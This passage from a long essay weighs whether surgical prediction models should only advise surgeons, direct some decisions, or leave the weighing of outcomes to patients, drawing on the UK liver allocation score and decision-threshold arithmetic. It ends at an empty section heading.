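Three reviews from 2026 reach similar conclusions in other specialties. In heart and chest surgery, Hassan and Zarif would let AI refine a conventional risk score and leave the surgical team to weigh the result against anatomy and technical feasibility. Yapıcı's *Who Is the Surgeon Now* surveys 73 papers on AI in orthopaedics, most of them retrospective, and concludes that AI should assist a surgeon who stays accountable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, by Leivaditis,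 Mulita and colleagues, also reserves certain duties for surgeons, but would give a model more weight as the evidence for it improves. All three reviews are reasoned opinion rather than experiment, so their conclusions are only as good as their arguments, of which four matter most.

### Facts missing from the data

The first argument concerns information:

1. A prediction reflects only the facts that a model's developers included.
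2. Surgeons often learn other facts that bear on whether to operate.
3. A surgeon who has both the prediction and these facts can decide better than a rule based on the prediction alone.
4. Therefore, the surgeon should be free to set the prediction aside.

*Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* (Ben Hmido, Abder Rahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from bowel surgery, where the join between two ends of bowel sometimes leaks. A model might advise against an approach because similar patients have often had leaks, without taking account of this patient's earlier operations or what the surgeon finds inside the abdomen. Something similar could happen to Carol if she had filled in her questionnaire a week after her sister's funeral. Her mental-health score of 35 puts her in the group in which 22.7% were dissatisfied, but a surgeon who knew about the funeral would doubt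 that she belonged there and could ask her to repeat the questionnaire.

The third premise is weak. Extra facts help only if the surgeon weighs them well, and Patel's remark about angles suggests that surgeons overvalue what they can measure. Clinicians who overrule software are also often wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI model's answer. When they disagreed with that answer and rejected it, they were right only 31.7% of the time.

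Defenders can fairly reply that these clinicians were reading images, so they had no private knowledge of a patient to draw on. But this reply supports only a narrower claim, that a surgeon has good reason to depart from a prediction when she can name a relevant fact the model lacks, such as Carol's bereavement. It gives little support to a surgeon who only has a feeling that the patient will do well. The argument also weakens as developers give the model more facts. Mooney's own project aims to collect richer data than existing registries hold, though no database will include everything that might distort a questionnaire.

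### Someone must be answerable

The second argument would hold even if the model had all the facts:

1. Someone must be able to explain a decision about surgery to the patient and answer for it if it goes wrong.
2. Software cannot do this.
3. It is unfair to hold surgeons answerable for decisions that they had no power to change.
4. Therefore, if surgeons are to answer for these decisions, they must have the authority to make them.

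Ben Hmido and colleagues say that accountability must stay with the surgeon, and worry that relying on an opaque model leaves nobody responsible. Leivaditis and colleagues list duties that a surgical team cannot delegate, including judging whether a prediction applies to a particular patient, recognising unsafe advice and explaining the reasoning.

A hospital that adopted a prediction rule could answer for it in place of the surgeon, as hospitals already answer for other rules about who gets treated. Leivaditis and colleagues themselves hold developers responsible for design and hospitals for local testing. They warn against using the surgeon as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for failures beyond her control. However the law divides the blame, a surgeon is in a bad position if she formally approves every prediction without being able to check it.

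Supporters of purely advisory use reply that a hospital can defend a rule in general without having considered Carol's case. If she is refused surgery under the rule, someone who knows her case has to judge whether the rule fits it and be able to act on that judgment. This seems right, but it doesn't show that predictions should only advise. A hospital could let a prediction set the default and allow the surgeon to overrule it. The surgeon would then have the power the argument requires, even though the use would be directive.

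### Operations cannot be undone

A doctor can stop a drug that does harm, but a surgeon cannot give Carol back the joint surfaces removed in a knee replacement. Yapıcı notes that errors in orthopaedics may disable people permanently. This gives a third argument:

1. Surgeons cannot reverse most operations.
2. The harder an error is to reverse, the more checking a decision deserves beforehand.
3. A surgeon who is free to reject a prediction provides a check.
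4. Therefore, surgeons should keep that freedom.

Leivaditis and colleagues accept the second premise but also state the main objection. If a well-tested model consistently outperforms unaided judgement, a surgeon who ignores it in favour of personal experience may harm patients. Patients also most need the more accurate judgement when the decision is irreversible. They reply that a model deserves more influence if it has proved accurate in other hospitals and in patients like this one. A surgeon who keeps ignoring such a model without good reason may be as irresponsible as one who follows it blindly.

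The argument is also one-sided. It gives a surgeon good grounds to refuse an operation that a model favours, since she can usually still operate later, but no grounds to operate when the model predicts a poor result. With a burst aneurysm, refusing to operate is as irreversible as operating. Waiting can also do harm in other conditions. Patel describes patients with spinal stenosis, a narrowing around the nerves, who spend six to eight months in non-surgical treatment without improving.

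### Skill may decay

The fourth argument looks beyond the individual patient:

1. Surgeons develop and keep their judgement by using it.
2. They will use it less if predictions settle their decisions.
3. They will still need it when a model is unavailable or wrong.
4. Therefore, they should go on making the decisions.

Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, are most concerned about trainees. Their example is a junior surgeon planning treatment for a complex fracture near a joint. If software immediately supplies the classification, a way to fix the bone and the likely outcome, the trainee may become good at checking answers without learning to produce them.

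The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors inspect the bowel for growths, sometimes with AI software that highlights them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. In procedures done without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

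A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their original rate. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. Together, the two studies leave deskilling unproven even in colonoscopy. Detecting a polyp is also quite different from deciding on an operation. In heart surgery, Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac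 Surgery and Surgical Training*, call the erosion of manual skill plausible but not established.

A deeper problem is that the colonoscopy software only highlighted possible growths, and the doctors decided what to do about them. If their skill did decay, limiting the software to advice did not prevent it.

Vaishya and Vaish propose that trainees form their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, then compare the two and decide. Trainees would also take regular "AI-off" tests. The proposal follows aviation, where pilots rely heavily on automation but practise flying by hand. That parallel is awkward for the argument that predictions should only advise, however. If practice keeps pilots competent while automation does much of the flying, a hospital might use predictions to settle some decisions and preserve surgeons' judgement through exercises.

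### Advice in name only

All four arguments assume that the surgeon actually decides. Leivaditis and colleagues point out that a "nominally advisory" prediction can carry great weight if clinicians routinely defer to it or if the hospital makes it hard to depart from. Sánchez notes that someone can satisfy a requirement for a "human in the loop" by countersigning a recommendation without reading it. Clinicians may also defer to protect themselves. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, observes that they may find an AI recommendation easier to defend than their own judgement, even when that judgement is better.

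Clinicians who often agree with an AI are not necessarily deferring to it, though. In the ear study, clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of disagreements, and their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of those cases, so they were usually right to change their minds.

The number of times a surgeon overrules the model also doesn't show whether the surgeon is exercising judgement well. Suppose a model gives the wrong advice for 10 of 100 patients, and two surgeons each overrule it five times. One overrules it only where it is wrong, which leaves five errors. The other picks patients at random and, on average, corrects 0.5 errors and creates 4.5 new ones, for a total of 14. Both have an override rate of 5%, but only the first has improved on the model. A hospital therefore needs to find out whether its surgeons catch bad predictions. If they rarely do, Leivaditis and colleagues would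 have the hospital govern the system according to its actual influence rather than its label.

### Conditions for advisory use

Surgeons need to be free in practice to override a prediction. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, argues that clinicians cannot supervise a system unless they have enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it. A surgeon who must persuade a committee every time she disagrees with a prediction has little freedom to override it.

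Written records show how surgeons use a prediction. Leivaditis and colleagues want surgeons to write down their reasons when they depart materially from a recommendation. But if only departures require paperwork, agreeing becomes the easier option and the advice starts to work like a default. Sánchez avoids this by preferring that surgeons record their reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. Ben Hmido and colleagues would have clinicians document their own impression beside the prediction, which would also show whether the prediction changed their minds. The form can be short. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, a technical design for hospital software, suggests a brief reason for disagreement with no compulsory free text.

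The display should also show how uncertain the prediction is. Velicki and colleagues warn that a probability shown to two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify. Yapıcı thinks telling clinicians when not to trust a result may matter more than explaining how the model reached it. Ben Hmido and colleagues propose a warning when a patient differs markedly from those in the training data. In the invented example of 400 knee patients, Carol's surgeon would see the margin of error as well as the percentage. The surgeon would also read, under Patel's heading of things the model cannot predict, that the model did not consider mental health, and could then look at Carol's own score.

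The hospital first has to know whether the model works for its own patients. Patel is wary of "plug-and-play" models because results at one hospital may not carry over to another. Hassan and Zarif recommend a trial in "silent mode", in which the model makes predictions that no clinician sees while the hospital compares them with its patients' outcomes. Surgeons would see the predictions only if they proved accurate enough.

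## The case for predictions that direct some decisions

A silent trial can show that a model is accurate, but the hospital must still decide what happens when a surgeon disagrees with it. Supporters of directive use argue that if the model is right more often than the surgeon, letting her ignore it harms patients. They would let some predictions trigger a review, set a default or block an operation.

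### Disagreement between surgeons

Mroz and Habboub, who lead a project on AI-guided spine care at Cleveland Clinic, cite two national surveys of American spine surgeons. The surveys found 69% disagreement about how to treat a slipped disc that has come back, and 75% about how to treat lower back pain. Some of this disagreement is harmless because two treatments can be equally good, but where one is better, some patients are getting the worse one.

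In Cleveland Clinic's *Can Artificial Intelligence Point the Way to Better Spine Care?* (2023), Mroz says patients with a narrowed spinal canal in the lower back should get the same operation wherever they live. That goes too far if, as Mooney says, patients with nearly identical scans want relief from different problems. But a patient's wishes cannot justify differences that come from the surgeon's training or local habit.

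Fees can also affect the decision, because a surgeon who is paid for each operation loses income by recommending physiotherapy. Guidelines leave so much to her judgement that she might not notice a slight bias towards operating. A fixed rule would apply the same standard whatever the fee, but the institution that writes the rule has its own finances to consider. Mroz and Habboub want AI to find the best decision "within a given cost and reimbursement model", so a rule might replace the surgeon's incentive to operate with a hospital's or insurer's incentive to save money.

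Disagreement among surgeons suggests that some of them are choosing badly, but it doesn't suggest that a model would choose better. Surgeons who agree could also be choosing badly, because they could all be following the same bad rule.

### Formulas against experts

The evidence that formulas predict better than experts comes mostly from outside surgery. Psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty comparisons between experts and simple formulas. In nearly all of them, the formula predicted at least as well as the expert. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 such studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts often did about as well as the formulas, but clearly did better in only a small minority of the studies.

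One likely reason is that a formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while a surgeon may take diabetes very seriously just after a diabetic patient has done badly and hardly consider it a month later. Few of the studies were about whether to operate, though, so they are a reason to test surgical models against surgeons rather than assume the result.

Meehl also explained when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the equation. A surgeon who knows about Carol's bereavement is in a similar position.

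But experts also make exceptions for worse reasons. When a surgeon overrules a model on a choice between two options, either the surgeon or the model is right, so overruling helps only if the surgeon is right more than half the time. If surgeons were right as often as the clinicians who rejected the AI's answers in the ear-image study, overruling a model 100 times would correct about 32 wrong decisions and reverse about 68 right ones.

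Loftus, Upchurch and colleagues (2020), in *Mysteries, Epistemological Modesty, and Artificial Intelligence in Surgery*, make a moral argument from accuracy. Surgeons often blame chance when a patient has an unexpected complication. If a better tool would have predicted the complication, Loftus and colleagues say, blaming chance shows ignorance and complacency rather than epistemological modesty, the recognition that one's knowledge is limited. They add that relying on individual judgement in such cases may cause preventable harm.

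The paper cites a test of six older scores on 1,380 patients having bowel surgery. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.46 to 0.61, little better than guessing and sometimes worse. MySurgeryRisk, a machine-learning system that uses 285 variables, scored between 0.82 and 0.94 for eight complications. These results come from different patients and outcomes, so the gap may exaggerate the advantage of machine learning. In a comparison for emergency surgery that the paper cites, a machine-learning calculator scored 0.92 and the NSQIP calculator 0.90.

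Loftus and colleagues conclude that surgeons will have a "professional and moral imperative" to use machine learning in shared decision-making if it consistently outperforms both them and the NSQIP calculator. They advocate augmentation, in which the model improves a decision that people still make. They also want "astute clinicians" to interpret the output, because a faulty model could quickly affect many patients.

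An argument for letting predictions direct decisions must also assume that surgeons who see a better prediction will too often fail to act on it. A hospital should be as cautious about trusting its model as it asks its surgeons to be about trusting their own judgement.

### Cleveland Clinic's simulated gains

Mroz and Habboub make the most ambitious claim for AI-guided selection. Their team analysed about 3,300 patients who had a lumbar laminectomy at Cleveland Clinic hospitals between 2007 and 2017. The model used more than 120 variables, including some on surgeon quality. About half the patients improved by at least the minimal clinically important difference, which counted as success. The model predicted that the success rate would have been at least 75% if AI had helped to choose the patients, procedures and surgeons. A further simulation estimated savings of up to $25,000 per case.

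These figures are predictions about past patients, none of whom were treated differently because of the model. The success rate alone also doesn't show how many patients would have missed an operation that helped them. Suppose 1,650 of the 3,300 operations succeeded. A perfect model that turned away 1,100 of the patients whose operations failed would have raised the success rate to 75% (1,650 of 2,200). A cruder model could have reached the same rate by approving only 1,600 patients, 1,200 of whom had successful operations, but 450 people would have missed an operation that helped them. The real calculation was more complicated because the simulation also changed procedures and surgeons, but the same limitation applies.

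The definition of success matters too. By 2023 the team had developed a "utilization metric", which measures an operation's success by the patient's later use of care, including office visits, phone calls and scans. Low use is ambiguous, because a patient may stop phoning when she is well or when she has given up on the clinic.

At that time the team still had to validate the model. They hoped to deploy it within Cleveland Clinic later that year and perhaps license it to a company. Mroz described an advisory tool that could estimate a patient's chance of meaningful improvement and suggest another treatment if surgery was not the best option. The simulation comes closer to supporting directive use, because it assumes that people act on the model's choices.

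### Three limited forms of direction

A hospital could act on these arguments without letting a model make every decision. The mildest option is to require a second opinion when the surgeon and the model disagree. In the invented hospital where finer groups put Carol's chance of clear improvement at 32%, a surgeon who recommended a new knee would have to send her to a colleague before booking the operation. The rule should also apply when a surgeon turns away someone with a good prediction, since otherwise it could only reduce the number of operations.

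Second opinions take time. If the surgeon and the model disagreed about 15% of 1,000 patients, the hospital would need 150 extra consultations. When surgeons disagree as much as they did in the spine surveys, a second opinion may also reflect little more than another surgeon's habits. The second surgeon should at least record a view before seeing either the prediction or the first surgeon's recommendation.

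A default that the surgeon can override has more influence. Carol would go to physiotherapy unless her surgeon gave a reason against it, such as her bereavement. This works well for Meehl's broken-leg cases. The hospital could later check which kinds of reason led to good decisions and advise surgeons against using the others. But a busy surgeon might leave the default in place without thinking, and Carol would lose her operation.

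The strictest of the three would prohibit surgery at extreme predicted risk. For example, a hospital might refuse any planned operation with a predicted risk of death above 20%. This rule would affect few patients, so it looks cautious but is hard to test. If 50 past patients had predictions near 20% and 10 of them died, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 31%. Once the rule was in force, the hospital would no longer perform planned surgery on patients above 20%, so it could not find out whether the model was still right about them.

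High risk is also a poor reason to refuse someone who will die without the operation. A sensible rule for refusing surgery would have to compare the patient's prospects with and without it, as the UK already does when it allocates livers.

### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

Since March 2018, a formula has determined which patient is first offered many of the UK's donated livers. NHS Blood and Transplant runs the scheme, and its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) explains how it chose the formula. Starting in 2013, a working group looked for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. The group recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit, which is how much longer a patient is expected to live with a particular liver than without a transplant.

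The group could have chosen a different goal. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, describes two. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first, although they may not live as long afterwards. Ranking by utility favours those who would live longest after a transplant, but they are often less ill and could have waited. Ranking by benefit combines the two. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports a simulation in which ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and maximised life-years across the population.

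NHS Blood and Transplant calculates the Transplant Benefit Score as:

TBS = M₂ − M₁

M₁ is the patient's expected survival over the next five years on the waiting list, and M₂ is the expected survival over five years after a transplant from this donor. Both are in days, so neither can exceed about 1,826.

Each estimate comes from a survival curve, which gives the chance of still being alive at each time t. A standard formula for such a curve is:

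S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(Σ βᵢXᵢ)

S₀(t) is the survival curve for a reference patient, each Xᵢ is a fact about the patient such as a blood-test result, and each βᵢ is the weight of that fact. If the reference patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year and another patient's facts give an exponent of 2, that patient's chance is 0.8², or 64%. The area under a patient's curve over five years is the number of days the patient can expect to be alive in that period.

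The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. The original weights for predicting survival on the waiting list came from data on 4,827 adults who registered between 2006 and 2012. The score is therefore a statistical formula with fixed weights, like EuroSCORE II, rather than machine learning.

When a liver becomes available from a donor who has died of brain injury, patients in immediate danger and a few other groups come first. The system then scores the remaining compatible adults for that liver and ranks them. The highest-scoring patient's transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond to the offer and may accept the liver only for that patient. If it declines, the offer goes to the next patient.

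The score ranks patients, rather than advising a single surgeon, so that the health service can compare people whom no one surgeon has met. NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* counted 584 adults on the active waiting list at the end of March 2025. They were spread across the country, and a surgeon in Edinburgh cannot judge whether someone in Cambridge needs the liver more than her own patient does. She also has a duty to her own patient.

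This is step 4 on the five-step scale because the prediction controls access to the operation. The surgeon can still refuse a liver that seems unsuitable, but she cannot move her patient up the list.

The score directs only some liver transplants. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to transplant centres, which choose the recipients themselves. A random tenth of the livers that reach the main waiting list go to a separate route for patients with unusual conditions, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Over the scheme's first 90 months, 2,389 livers went to patients ranked by the score, a little over a third of the number of transplants from deceased donors in that period.

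### Younger patients and the five-year limit

The most serious criticism is that the score disadvantages younger adults. Suppose a young patient would live 30 years with a transplant and three years without it, while an older patient would live 12 years with a transplant and one year without it. The transplant would give the young patient 27 more years and the older patient 11. But the score counts only the first five years, in which the young patient gains two years and the older patient gains four, so the older patient gets the liver.

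PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, quotes a modelling study that used records from Scotland's liver transplant unit to compare the score across age groups. Younger and older patients had similar scores for disease severity, but the formula produced very different predictions of benefit.

| Age | Median predicted survival without transplant | Median predicted survival with transplant | Median benefit score |
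|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or over | 263 days | 1,599 days | 1,317 |
| 25 to 49 | 861 days | 1,573 days | 706 |

Predicted survival after a transplant barely differs between the groups, so almost all of the difference in benefit comes from how long patients would survive without one. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, though its designers meant it to measure benefit.

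Giving priority to people who will die soonest is defensible. The objection is that the scheme was presented as counting the years a transplant adds, but it left out most of the years a young patient could gain. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the designers chose a five-year period because data for it were readily available. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group had warned about its effect on young adults.

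BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. Narayanan and colleagues describe Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old who learned by accident that the score existed. She found that doctors could not override it and that she could not appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

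NHS Blood and Transplant rejected the claim that nobody under 40 could receive a liver through the score. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 received a liver this way, and another 285 received one by other routes. These figures disprove the claim, but they do not show that young patients had a fair chance.

### Patients with cancer

The formula also went wrong for patients with liver cancer. Narayanan and colleagues explain that it predicted a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival on the list lowers the score, and for three years the score rarely directed livers to patients with cancer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) called for algorithms that patients and clinicians can easily understand.

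The scheme used separate models for people with and without cancer, built from different groups of past patients. The cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable on its own, so the problem appeared only when someone compared the models' predictions for the same patient. The weights were fixed and readable, but this did not prevent the error or make it quick to find.

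NHS Blood and Transplant updated the weights in October 2022. Seven months later, it set the weight for being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although that factor had been statistically significant. People therefore still exercised judgement over the scheme, but by changing the formula for everyone rather than making exceptions for individual patients.

### The operators' defence and the review

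The scheme's operators reply that difficult choices are unavoidable and that it saves lives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not get worse. But the UK had introduced the score and the national waiting list together. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing may explain some of the improvement, because it sent livers to regions with more very ill patients.

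The longer-term results are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the periods since, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic fell in those years and may explain the higher figures, but the early improvement also may not have lasted. One-year survival after a transplant did not differ significantly.

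The draft report of a formal review has since recommended substantial changes. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile-duct disease that often affects young adults, responded in September 2025 with *NLOS*, which supports the draft's proposals for a score based on need, a way for patients to appeal, and a tool that shows how the score is calculated. The draft also says that the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. The charity complains that some changes agreed earlier had still not happened after more than five years.

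Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reports that the review is complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford will lead the work of implementing it. Rowe is apparently the same specialist who co-wrote the 2023 criticism of the score.

This history gives some support to letting predictions direct decisions. Because the scheme used a written formula, outsiders could calculate its effect on young people and patients with cancer. The same biases would have been much harder to find in the private judgements of surgeons at seven centres. But errors in the formula also applied to everyone it ranked, and patients had no individual remedy while the operators worked on a correction. A hospital that makes predictions binding would need a quick appeals process as well as regular monitoring.

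### Scarce livers and elective operations

The strongest reason for a common rule in liver transplantation is that there are too few donor livers. BBC News reported that 69 people had died in a year while waiting for one. Someone has to choose which patients receive a liver, even if no prediction is very accurate.

Knee replacement is different because hospitals can buy more artificial joints. Operating rooms and staff are scarce in many health services, so Carol's operation may delay someone else's, but a health service can add capacity if it is willing to pay. The supply of livers can also grow, but no amount of spending can guarantee a suitable one when a patient needs it. NICE reports that 58% of livers donated after the donor's heart had stopped went unused in 2024–25, and that wider use of a procedure that restores blood flow could allow about 150 more transplants a year.

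A shortage of operating time could justify using predictions to decide who goes first, but not refusing Carol altogether if she was willing to wait. If the hospital had an open slot tomorrow, turning her away would help nobody else on the list. The hospital would need another reason to refuse her, such as good evidence that the operation would do her more harm than good.

Ranking knee patients would also require a common measure of benefit. The liver score counts days alive, which is too narrow for some patients. In PSC Support's joint response, a 46-year-old describes an itch so constant that sleep was almost impossible, but the score does not count suffering on the waiting list. Knee surgery is done almost entirely to relieve pain and improve movement, so a score for knee patients would have to weigh pain relief against mobility in the same way for everyone.

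A compulsory second opinion, or a default that surgeons can override, could be worthwhile even in a hospital with plenty of operating time, provided that the model identified enough mistaken decisions to justify the delays and new mistakes it caused.

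## The case for leaving the weighing to the patient

A hospital can't correct mistaken decisions until someone has defined what counts as a mistake. If Carol turns down a knee replacement because she dreads the recovery, even though the surgery would probably have eased her pain, a model trained on pain scores would class her decision as an error. On the third view of who should decide, her decision is not an error, because it is up to her to weigh the pain relief against the recovery.

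James Weinstein, a surgeon, and Ogan Gurel, a physician who researches patient decision-making, defended this view in the Los Angeles Times in July 2026. They describe a retired teacher whose AI symptom checker had flagged an abnormal heart rhythm and "favored" an invasive procedure. The teacher arrived frightened and convinced that only one path was correct. Conversation showed that the teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring, also backed by good evidence, suited those aims better.

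Weinstein and Gurel claim only that the software lacked information about what the patient wanted, not that it got the medicine wrong. But they go too far in calling "What matters most to you?" a question that AI is unable to address. Software can easily ask the question and use the answer, though it can't answer for the patient. Weinstein and Gurel also don't say how the teacher fared afterwards, or where they got their estimate that about a quarter of American health spending depends on decisions of this kind. Weinstein also leads a health group at Microsoft, so he is hardly hostile to the technology.

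### Deriving the decision threshold

A short calculation makes the argument more exact. Let p be the predicted chance that surgery succeeds, B the patient's gain if it does, and H her loss if it fails, including the pain and the wasted months. Assume for now that nobody improves without surgery. On average, operating gains her pB and costs her (1 − p)H, so it is worthwhile when:

pB > (1 − p)H

Adding pH to both sides gives p(H + B) > H. Dividing by H + B then gives the decision threshold:

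p > H / (H + B)

Only the ratio of H to B matters, so the patient can measure them in any unit. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a statistical paper, applies the same formula to deciding whether to treat someone who may have a disease. It describes the ratio as "typically subjective" and expected to vary between clinicians and between patients.

Suppose two patients, David and Ruth, each have a 68% chance of successful surgery. David can no longer do his job, and for him success would be twice as good as failure would be bad (H = 1, B = 2). His threshold is 33%, so he accepts. Ruth looks after her husband and cannot easily spend months recovering. For her, failure would be three times as bad as success would be good (H = 3, B = 1), so her threshold is 75% and she declines. Both decisions are right because, in their own units, David can expect to gain 0.68 × 2 − 0.32 × 1 = 1.04 from surgery,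 while Ruth can expect to lose 0.28.

In the invented hospital that gave Carol a 32% chance of clear improvement, a rule with a 50% cut-off would deny her surgery. But by her own values, she should accept it if the benefit of success is more than about 2.1 times the harm of failure (0.68 / 0.32). Across the margin of error, from 23% to 41%, the required ratio falls from 3.3 to 1.4. If she values success at five times the harm of failure, she should accept surgery anywhere in that range, but if she values it at twice the harm, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether she should accept.

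Few people could put numbers on B and H. *How do physicians decide to treat* describes the threshold as the probability at which a physician is indifferent between treating and not treating. A surgeon can look for the same point in a patient, for example by asking Carol whether she would have the operation if it helped nine people in ten, then five in ten, then two in ten. Her threshold is roughly where she starts to hesitate.

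### Whose threshold a recommendation contains

A model that issues "operate" or "do not operate" must contain somebody's threshold, even if its developers didn't think of it that way. A 50% cut-off implies that, for every patient, failure is as bad as success is good. If everyone who survives benefits, a ban on planned surgery above a 20% predicted risk of death is right only for patients to whom dying in surgery would be at least four times as bad as success would be good. That describes nearly everyone considering a knee replacement, but not someone whose disease will soon be fatal anyway.

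Medicine has been slow to build patients' values into such calculations. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out in *The threshold model revisited* that the original threshold model did not explicitly take the decision-maker's values into account, and they reformulated it to include them. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide for researchers, recommends discussing thresholds with clinical experts and groups of patients before testing how useful a model is, and warns that one threshold is unlikely to suit everybody. Consulting patients would make a hospital's cut-off more representative, but it still wouldn't suit every patient. For example, the average of David's and Ruth's thresholds is 54%, and a rule based on it would still send Ruth for surgery at 68%.

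### Value-flexibility and its critics

The best-known version of this argument is McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019), which examined Watson for Oncology. This IBM system sorted cancer treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended, and ranked them by disease-free survival. A patient with a terminal illness might care more about comfort, but nothing on the screen indicated that the ranking favoured a longer life. McDougall feared a return to the paternalism of "doctor knows best", with the computer in the doctor's place, and argued that discussing the patient's values afterwards would not be enough, because the patient would be reacting to a list that someone else had already ordered.

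McDougall's remedy is value-flexible AI, in which each patient's values shape the ranking from the start. With a value-flexible knee model, David and Ruth would each state how they weigh success against failure, and the model would then recommend surgery to David but not to Ruth.

Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied that Watson only gave advice, and that the clinician and the patient still decided. Doctors have always been able to bias patients by how they present options, and he hoped that algorithms might bias them less. He also argued that machine learning could account for patients' values better than overworked oncologists do. But he ended by worrying that including those values might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical, which is hard to reconcile with his praise for personalisation. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), McDougall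 answered that the original argument had described opportunities as well as risks.

Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decision doesn't answer the main point, since advice to operate depends on a threshold just as an order does. His worry about opacity is better founded. If software showed only a recommendation against surgery, Ruth's surgeon could not tell whether it came from the state of her knee or from her own priorities. Showing the predicted 68% beside her threshold of 75% would avoid this problem.

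Gerdes, in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, defends ranked lists by arguing that too much information also undermines a patient's autonomy. Without a ranking, a patient might have to compare the treatments two at a time, and five treatments make ten pairs. This is a serious problem in cancer care, where there may be many possible drugs, but a much smaller one in treating a knee. Gerdes also suggests that a ranking can reflect what a rational person would consider in their best interest. But David and Ruth are both rational, and no single ranking would suit them both.

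Researchers could test whether a system respects patients' values. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose measuring value-congruence, a term from research on decision aids for the match between what patients choose and what they value. A hospital could record each patient's threshold before showing the prediction, then count how many make a choice consistent with it. If many people like Ruth chose surgery at 68%, the display or the consultation might be pushing them towards it.

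### Language models and stated preferences

Patients can also ask a chatbot whether to have an operation, and its answer will contain value judgements too. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, 2026) gave 12 language models and 25 physicians 50 dilemmas in which both options were medically reasonable, such as whether to detain a psychiatric patient or respect the patient's wish to leave. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Each model answered each dilemma ten times, and a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases. Consulting several doctors would probably show a patient that the choice was open, but asking the same chatbot several times probably would not.

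Most of the models had priorities within the range found among the physicians, so their advice was not outlandish. Chandak and colleagues are more concerned that one widely used model would apply its particular priorities to many patients. Their measurements are approximate, because pairs of physicians agreed on average only 59% of the time when they independently labelled which values each option promoted or violated.

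Telling a chatbot what a patient wants may change its recommendation only a little. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested four models on two cases, one in cancer care and one in heart care. Each case had one version with no stated preferences and 12 with a statement from the patient, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Every response to these statements acknowledged the patient's values, but the recommendations shifted by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale of aggressiveness from 1 to 5. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but that shift is four points, so the correct figure is about 13% to 27%, which matches the paper's own index.

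A small shift may be appropriate when a preference has little bearing on the case. The direction of the shift is more informative, and it matched the patient's stated preference 62.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. This study was a small pilot in which the models rated their own aggressiveness, and newer models have since replaced those in both studies. Even so, a chatbot's statement that it has considered a patient's wishes is poor evidence that those wishes affected its advice. Asking Ruth for her threshold and comparing it with a validated prediction is cruder, but anyone can check the result.

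### What a neutral display requires

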